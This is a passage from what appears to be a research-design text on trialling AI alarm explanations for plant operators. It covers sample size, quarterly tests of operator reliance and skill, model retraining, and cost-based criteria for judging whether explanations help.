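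The trial has to be this large mainly to detect whether operators overrule more correct alerts. Catching 65 per cent of errors instead of 50 would add only 0.75 correct decisions per 100 alerts. That gain would disappear if the share of correct alerts that operators follow fell by 0.8 percentage points. A trial lasting a few weeks at one plant could not detect a fall that small. A year-long trial at ten plants could measure it to within about half a percentage point, or somewhat less precisely if crews differ a lot.

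Every three months, the operators would also judge 40 past alerts away from the controls, first alone and then with the AI. Their first answers would show whether their own skill was fading, and researchers would use the changes from first to second answers to measure relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Researchers could also add wrong AI outputs to these sessions, because doing so in a live alarm system would be too dangerous. They would track the model's accuracy every month and retrain it for both groups at the same time, so that drift affected both equally.

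Before starting, each plant would set a cost for a missed fault and for a wasted inspection. Explanations would pass the test if they reduced the total cost, including the time spent reading them, even in the final months after the novelty had worn off. The researchers should also calculate the cost of following every alert. If that would have been lower than the cost of the crews' own decisions, both with and without explanations, improving the explanations would matter less than deciding which alerts still need a person's judgement.
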